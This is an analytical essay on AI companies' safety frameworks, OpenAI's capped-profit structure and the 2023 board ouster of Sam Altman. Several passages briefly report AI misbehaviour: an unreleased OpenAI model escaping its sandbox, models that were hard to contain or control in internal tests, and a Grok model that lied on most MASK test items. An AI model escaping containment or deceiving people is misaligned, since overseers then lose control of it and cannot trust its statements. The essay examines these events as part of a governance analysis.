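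Anthropic also argues that the early thresholds were badly drawn. It found detailed lists of required safeguards "overly rigid", and it had concluded in 2024 that models at the autonomy level it first chose as a trigger did not need its stronger protections. This argument is plausible, since the rules were written in 2023 about models that did not yet exist. It justifies redrawing the thresholds, but not dropping the promise to pause at the new ones.

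Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a more revealing reason, which was that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting otherwise could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. His account suggests that the old promise had some force, because people would not have felt this pressure if the test results had no consequences. But the people under pressure worked for the company that ran the tests. A strict rule therefore gives a company a reason to misjudge its own models, and loosening the rule lets the company assess them honestly but continue regardless of the result.

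Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that developers need enormous sums from investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of returns. Anthropic revised its policy even before it became inconvenient. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", so nobody will find out whether it would have kept the promise in that situation.

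A company can still relax such a rule whenever following it would harm the business. Gallagher proposes separating the roles, as in American financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. That would also address Karnofsky's problem, as long as the people who run the tests do not lose money when a model fails them.

### Disputed releases

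In three releases, companies had to interpret their own safety rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. The safety researcher Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear. The dispute also led to an allegation that OpenAI had breached California's AI safety law, SB 53.

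The same month, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that further tests by Google had confirmed the model was safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card a week later, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If Google did these tests before launch, it kept its promise, but outsiders could not have known that it had.

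xAI had the clearest rule. In August 2025 it set a limit under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework was precise enough for anyone to see the conflict, but xAI could still settle it by reinterpreting the rule, much as Schelling expected of people backing away from a commitment.

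### Delays and restrictions

The best evidence that a framework changed what a company did is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic switched on stronger protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, though it had not established that it had. The protections included classifiers that took extra computing power and blocked some harmless questions. Anthropic thinks its policy succeeded as a "forcing function", meaning that the prospect of reaching a threshold made teams finish safety work that might otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities.

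Anthropic had other reasons to do this work. It could face ruinous lawsuits if its model helped someone build a weapon, and the theft of its weights would badly damage its business. OpenAI switched on similar biological safeguards two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release, so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. This may be correct, but the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard to match the protections it had ready.

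Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger example of restraint, but it is weaker evidence that safety frameworks constrain companies. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The public first got a model of this class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic gave up some general sales in the meantime. However, no rule in its policy required the restriction, since the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, not hacking. Anthropic's leaders chose it themselves, and they also had business reasons to do so. A cyberattack using the model would have damaged the company, and a new model can be expensive to run for everyone.

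OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used to test it. It also moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. These steps were probably costly, but OpenAI took them in response to an incident, and a company whose model can escape its test environment has legal and practical reasons to stop and fix the problem. Computing power was also short. By 11 September, heavy use of the new GPT-6 Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That report came more than three weeks after the pause, so the shortage may not have influenced the decision to pause.

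On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He added that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

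One LessWrong reader asked whether the pause was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The staff transfers also make a fake pause less likely, because researchers who move to safety work cannot spend the same hours making models more capable.

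The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. The company had completed a record $81 billion share offering eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking may explain the rise. The episode is still hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument for dropping the old promise, because nine months after Anthropic declined to commit to pausing alone, it chose to delay alone and remained one of the leading developers. But a six-week delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended pause. Amodei could also have cancelled it at any time, so although the delay shows that he was willing to wait, it doesn't show that the policy could have made him do so.

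### Unreleased models and calls for a law

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the companies should hold back much more. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its most powerful models. These models had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep them for internal use, offer narrower products to a few customers, or stop training stronger models.

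Most of the frameworks' rules apply to public release, but a model kept internal is still dangerous if it can escape or sabotage the company's research. The frameworks only partly cover this danger. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for "Critical" models, and Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than the models it has reported on. Anthropic can therefore use such a model for weeks before the public learns of the risk.

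Company leaders have meanwhile started asking governments to bind them all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already opposed slowing down (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Altman has also presented to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

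Amodei's November essay set out what a law might contain: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He also asked that federal law let states go further and keep compliant companies liable for harm. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Both proposals would address the fear of pausing alone.

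Asking for a law commits a leader to little until it passes, so these calls are weak evidence that the leaders would accept being bound. Amodei's are somewhat more credible because he rejected protection from state laws and from lawsuits, which companies often seek in return for regulation. Critics such as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project want stronger measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement.

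Amodei suggested that the law should make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference is a rough measure of how much further he would go if competitors had to do the same.

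## How did OpenAI's capped-profit structure work?

Safety frameworks set rules for particular models but don't change a company's ownership. OpenAI tried to change the ownership in March 2019, when it set up a company controlled by its existing nonprofit and capped what investors and staff could earn from it. The cap was so high that it probably had little effect on how OpenAI's leaders behaved, at least in the early years, but the nonprofit's control could have stopped them from acting as they wanted.

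### Why OpenAI gave up the pure nonprofit form

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Four years later they wanted far more money than donors were giving. When OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit structure, it said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It knew of no legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission.

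OpenAI really was short of money. GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI describes how Altman asked Microsoft in August 2017 for the computing power to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter". Musk, the biggest early donor, reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018. Jeremy Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019) adds that many rival laboratories did not pay market rates for computing because they belonged to companies with their own cloud services. Researchers were expensive too. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

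A nonprofit has no shares to sell. OpenAI wanted to offer investors and staff something like a start-up's shares without promising them everything it might earn from AGI.

### The partnership and its rules

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, a legal form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without managing it. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. The investors and employees were limited partners.

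The company's primary duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. Their paperwork began with a big purple box stating this. OpenAI also told investors that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if investors then received nothing.

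Two rules dealt with conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, which included every decision about payouts. The board had eight members in March 2019, of whom three (Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman) worked for the company. If only those three had held stakes, the other five would have decided whether to pay investors $500 million or spend the money on safety research.

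These rules kept directors from voting money to themselves, but they didn't address the influence of friendships or of a director's wish to see the company succeed. They may also have missed indirect interests. Reid Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and it is unclear from the announcement whether such a link counted as a stake.

Investors gained more power four months later, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in the court filings, the investment came with a requirement that limited partners who had contributed most of the capital approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, so it could block these decisions alone. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was also entitled to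 a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it.

In March OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a careful rival even if its investors got nothing, but by July its largest investor, Microsoft, could veto a merger. OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft, like every investor, had agreed to put the Charter first, but it would have had to win that argument against the company that supplied most of its money.

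### How the profit cap worked

The first round of investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap would have no effect on a share of $200 million. The profit participation units that staff received as pay were also capped, according to the National Law Review.

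The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected these caps to be lower, because the risk would fall as it made progress. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

An exhibit in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit lists a $20 million investment by the University of Michigan with a "target redemption" value of $2 billion. That is exactly 100 times the investment, so it is more likely to be the university's cap than an estimate of market value. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT* reported it as the stake's current value, and the Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* reported it as the stake's value once OpenAI went public. The Next Web names five early investors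 from the exhibit, who invested a total of $133 million. If all five had a cap of 100 times their investment, together they could have received at most $13.3 billion.

In 2019, even a fraction of that seemed unlikely. Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that his firm invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which would be a 5% stake. He sent his investors a letter of apology because he knew the deal looked "foolhardy". His firm's cap was $5 billion. An uncapped 5% stake would reach that value only when the company was worth $100 billion, or more if later investors diluted the stake.

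TechCrunch reported worries that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. OpenAI replied that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe to investors and staff. Who was right depends on how much OpenAI comes to earn. A cap of 100 times would barely limit returns from an ordinary successful technology company, but if OpenAI came to earn a large part of the world's income, the cap would leave its first investors with very little of the total.

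A lower multiple is also not necessarily a stricter limit, because later investors buy in at a higher price. Leaving dilution aside, investors reach the cap when the company's value equals the multiple times the valuation at which they invested. An investor with a cap of 100 times who bought in at a $1 billion valuation reaches it when the company is worth $100 billion. An investor with a cap of 7 times who bought in at $300 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in the spring of 2025, reaches it at $2.1 trillion. SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion around then. According to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2025), SoftBank was unlikely ever to make 100 times its money, which would have been $3 trillion, and early investors had more to gain from lifting the cap.

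### Lower caps, and a rule for raising them

Altman said in a short spoken remark in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". He seems to have meant the cap for new investors, but he may have been loosely describing how much more earlier investors' stakes could grow. For example, if OpenAI's value had risen twentyfold since the first round, a first-round stake could grow only another fivefold before reaching its 100-fold cap.

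Evidence from the trial supports the more natural reading. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo that put the return at $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. That is about seven times the investment, averaged over several deals that may have had different caps. A cap of 20 times on the first $1 billion and 6 times on the other $12 billion would produce the same total.

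Both GeekWire and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describe the $92 billion as Microsoft's projection or target. It was probably also the cap on Microsoft's return. When the deal was announced, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns up to a predetermined limit. Deal documents that Fortune had seen earlier that month gave $92 billion as the most Microsoft could make.

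The second change had the opposite effect. The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not announced this, and for three years press reports were the only evidence. Smith's memo is much better evidence, because a footnote shows a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. The rule is therefore fairly well established for Microsoft, but less certain for the first investors. The Economist described it as applying to their 100x cap, but the exhibit's figure for Michigan includes no increase, perhaps because it records only the starting amount.

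A cap that starts at 100 and rises by 20% each time equals 100 × 1.2ⁿ after *n* rises. It roughly doubles after four rises, to 207, and reaches about 619 after ten. The table assumes that the rule applied to every investor, with one rise a year from 2025 to 2034.

| Investor | Invested | Original limit | Limit after ten rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch's example | $10 million | $1 billion | $6.2 billion |
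| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Khosla Ventures | $50 million | $5 billion | $31 billion |
| Microsoft, to early 2023 | $13 billion | $92 billion | $570 billion |

There is a reasonable case for a rising cap, because a fixed one is worth less to investors the longer they take to reach it. To someone who expects 20% a year on other investments, $1 billion in ten years' time is worth only about $162 million today. A fixed cap therefore gives investors a reason to press for early profits, and a rising cap removes some of that pressure. But it also greatly changes the original promise, which was that everything above a known sum would eventually go to the nonprofit. With a rising cap, the nonprofit receives an excess only if profits exceed a limit that doubles about every four years.

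### Limiting returns and limiting conduct

OpenAI's profit cap and the nonprofit's control were separate safeguards, and a company could have either without the other, although critics and supporters often spoke of them together. The cap determined who would receive very large profits, and the nonprofit's control determined who could tell OpenAI's leaders what to do. When the Tech Oversight Project (2025) publicized a report on OpenAI's plans to restructure, it listed the loss of the profit caps and the loss of the duty to put public benefit first as separate dangers.

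An invented example shows when a cap should affect behaviour. An investor puts in $10 million with a cap of 100. There is a 90% chance of getting nothing back, a 9% chance of $100 million, and a 1% chance that the company builds AGI and the stake earns $100 billion. The company now faces two choices:

- **An early product launch.** It would raise the chance of the $100 million outcome from 9% to 19%. This is worth an extra $10 million to the investor on average, with or without the cap, because $100 million is far below the limit.
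- **Skipping safety work to reach AGI first.** It would raise the chance of the $100 billion outcome from 1% to 2%. Without a cap this is worth an extra $1 billion on average. With the cap, it is worth $10 million, because the investor can keep only $1 billion if the company succeeds.

The cap does nothing to discourage the early launch, but it removes 99% of the investor's financial reason to skip the safety work. This is the best argument for a cap, and it fits Altman's view that a company that built AGI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe" (roughly, everything of value that anyone could ever reach), which he said was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that most of the money OpenAI makes across its possible futures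 comes from profits above $1 trillion. If so, a cap can remove most of an investment's expected value without affecting the investor's returns in most outcomes.

OpenAI's choices in its first years mostly resembled the early launch. In March 2019 it planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. By July it had named Microsoft its preferred partner for commercializing its technology. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president, the goal that people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching it was important to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. OpenAI expanded its sales effort and its business for corporate customers.

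None of this was necessarily wrong, and OpenAI had said only that it would avoid products "today". But the cap did not protect the company from commercial pressure. Microsoft had influence in 2022 because it could withhold the next investment of up to $10 billion, and a limit on what it might eventually earn did not change that. Microsoft was also not close to reaching the limit. In the documents that Fortune saw, OpenAI expected to lose more than $500 million in 2022 and to have revenue of $1 billion in 2024.

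The cap also covered only part of what Microsoft stood to gain. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected the larger profits to come from selling cloud computing, which the cap did not limit. An investor that is also a supplier can therefore keep profiting from rapid growth long after reaching the cap.

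The effect was probably even weaker for OpenAI's own leaders. A cap reduces the money they could make from an extreme success, but they may care more about beating Google or being the first to build AGI. Profits above the cap go to the nonprofit, which gives its board a reason to want enormous profits too, although its directors would have to spend the money on the mission.

The cap was becoming more important by the time OpenAI removed it. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. At that price, an uncapped 1% stake would be worth $5 billion, the most Khosla's firm could have received under its original cap. From then on, a first-round investor might have had little to gain from further growth and a lot to lose from a disaster, and so might have favoured caution. It is impossible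 to know whether investors would have done so, because the capped shares became ordinary stock that month.

### Could anyone hold OpenAI to these terms?

The cap was unusually precise for a promise in this field. An accountant with the contracts could work out the most that each investor was due. The promise to put the Charter first was much vaguer, because leaders could present almost any commercial decision as a way to pay for the mission. In 2019, for example, Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI licensed some technology to fund its work on AGI, and would not do so if that was contrary to the mission. Both statements may well be true, but an outsider would struggle to identify a licence that went against the mission.

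Outsiders could not check the cap either. OpenAI published the multiple for the first round but kept the later ones private. The public got good evidence of Microsoft's terms only because Musk sued, and by then the caps no longer existed.

The structure's weakest point was that its terms could be changed. In its announcement, OpenAI said it hoped the structure would last until the mission was complete, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It described only its commitment to the mission as permanent, so it could raise or abolish the caps without breaking its word. Changes to the structure needed approval from both the nonprofit's board and Microsoft. In Schelling's example, the bet binds the buyer only if the third party refuses to release him. But Microsoft was an investor that would earn more if the caps were raised or abolished, so it had no good reason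 to veto either change.

An outright breach of the cap was less of a danger. Any payment above the cap would have come out of the nonprofit's share, so the nonprofit had a reason to object. If its directors had done nothing, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have stepped in. The main sanction for a chief executive who neglected the Charter was dismissal by the nonprofit's board, which tried dismissal in November 2023.

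## Could OpenAI's nonprofit board overrule the chief executive?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. The board could not get OpenAI's staff or its main investor to carry on without him, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

### Five days in November

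In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were outsiders who held no equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET. The outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever gave them his. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November all four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

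The public learned of it the next day. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it offered no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay in his job. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people left that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

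Over the weekend the directors discussed terms on which Altman might return. They also considered a merger with a competitor, Anthropic, which Sutskever described in a sworn deposition in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Toner told the other directors of the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, though Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled the other directors being much more supportive, but the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The directors would also have needed Microsoft's consent, unless it had given up its 2019 veto over mergers.

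On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision. They replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that evening Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there (Fortune, 2023).

By Monday about 700 employees had threatened to leave. Murati's name came first on their letter to the board, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Even after he changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the four remaining votes, because Altman and Brockman were off the board, and they could legally have kept Altman out.

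The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman told staff in a message OpenAI published that "we didn't lose a single employee". He rejoined the board in March 2024.

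### Staff, shares and Microsoft

Soon more than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. Few companies could replace 97% of their staff, and OpenAI depended on researchers its competitors also wanted.

Employees also had money at stake. Press reports that autumn described a plan for employees to sell shares, in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI's collapse would have ended the sale and made the shares close to worthless. It is hard to say how much this mattered to any one person. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his stake.

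Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on its board, and the directors did not warn it of the dismissal. But its offer to hire the whole staff made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. Nadella said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that she found the remark "terrifying" because it suggested complete control (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

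The threat also became stronger as more people joined it. An engineer might have shares worth $1 million if OpenAI survives and nothing if it doesn't, while moving to Microsoft is worth $600,000 to her either way. She should stay if she thinks OpenAI has more than a 60% chance of surviving. That chance depends on how many of her colleagues stay, so once she expects most of them to leave, she should leave too. The board therefore had very little time to convince people that the company would survive.

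Because the directors gave in, nobody knows how many signatories would have left. Each of them risked little by signing, since they would not have to leave if the threat worked.

The threat of losing the company should not easily sway a board whose only duty is to a mission. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever thought she was wrong in this case, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

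Her position is harder to defend because destroying OpenAI would not have stopped its work. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, much of the work would have continued there, under the same chief executive and without any nonprofit in charge. Even a director who didn't care about the value of the shares might therefore have thought it better to give in.

### What directors and executives said under oath

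Much of the insiders' account of the dispute became public in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk lost because he had sued too late. The witnesses testified under oath, but few were disinterested. Altman was a defendant. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute. Murati and Sutskever had founded their own AI companies, though Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI. Zilis worked for one of Musk's companies and had four children with him.

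Toner said that no single act had led to Altman's dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, had been cautiously optimistic that the nonprofit structure could withstand pressure from investors. But the structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. By 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," as Piedmont Exedra reported.

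In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reported that he spent about a year gathering the evidence. According to his deposition, he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but he collected the screenshots after the outside directors asked for them. Removal had not seemed feasible to him until several departures left a board on which most members were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, by disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear".

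The memo had serious weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and so did claims that Altman and Brockman had been forced out of earlier jobs. Sutskever didn't check these claims with anyone else. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

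Murati's testimony helped both sides. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", that he had sometimes deceived her, and that he was "creating chaos". But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for better reasons, according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). She also thought the directors had not followed a process that people could trust. Safety does not seem to have been her main concern, since Field quotes her as saying that her complaints were "completely management related".

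### Four disputes about safety reviews and releases

Several complaints concerned what Altman told or did not tell people about the review and release of products. The evidence for these complaints varies widely.

The evidence for the dispute over GPT-4 features comes from press reporting. Keach Hagey described the dispute in a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which Musk's lawyers later showed to Sutskever at his deposition. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a joint safety board run with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to the model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. If this is right, it is the clearest of the four cases, because a director checked a specific safety claim against documents and found it false.

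The account of the dispute over Microsoft's test in India also comes from journalists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that an employee stopped McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. (Mowshowitz describes the model as an early GPT-4.) Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. The complaint against him in this account is that he left the board to learn of Microsoft's lapse by chance.

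The sworn testimony about GPT-4 Turbo concerns what Altman told Murati, not what he told the board. She said he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the new model to bypass the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then made sure the model went through the review, techyes (2026) reported. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, using her screenshots, but did not speak to Kwon. By the time of his deposition, he realized he didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review.

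Musk's lawyers went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. This conflicts with Murati's account, if she meant the same model. The lawyers put their version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they were paying $1,500 an hour. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the lawyers' facts were true, so his opinion isn't evidence for them. His point also applies to Murati's milder account, since a false statement about a review is a problem for the board even if someone else corrects it in time.

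The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best supported of the four, but it had the least to do with a safety review. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, also a director then, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Neither claimed in these remarks that OpenAI had skipped a test or that Altman had lied about one, but the board could hardly have objected to a release it did not know about.

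Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said in court. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification for it, according to Quartz (2026). These answers don't address what he said about each review. Farrow and Marantz reported that when the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, on a tense call after the dismissal, he replied, "I can't change my personality." He told the reporters he did not recall saying this.

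### The outside review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not a full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old board's public statement had given its reasons accurately and that the directors had acted within their discretion. But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI. Taylor told reporters that the old board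 had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

There are reasons to be careful with the review's findings. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and by the time they received the findings, reversing that deal would have caused a second crisis. Farrow and Marantz reported that some later directors doubted the integrity of the review, and one saw a possible "need for another investigation". Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, and the summary does not fully vindicate Altman.

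The finding about product safety also seems narrower than it sounds. The directors apparently did not dismiss Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous, but they could still have lost trust in him partly because of what he told them about safety reviews.

### Why the board lost

The directors had some bargaining power, and they used it to limit Altman's victory. He returned without a board seat, he had to accept an outside review, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on. At about 2:30 on Monday morning he texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He may not have meant it, but the message suggests that he did not regard his return as certain. Some people conclude from these events that the nonprofit's control was always empty, because the staff and the money could leave at any time. This explains why three directors with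 a legal majority gave up within days, but not why Altman had to accept limits on his return.

Others think the board had enough power but used it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about losing Altman, although he had worked at the company for eight years. The directors gave the staff one vague sentence of explanation and made Murati interim chief executive without being sure that she would defend their decision. According to Toner, Murati said that she would not serve unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner thought that Murati's own support would have done much to legitimize it, and that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realizing how much she could influence the outcome.

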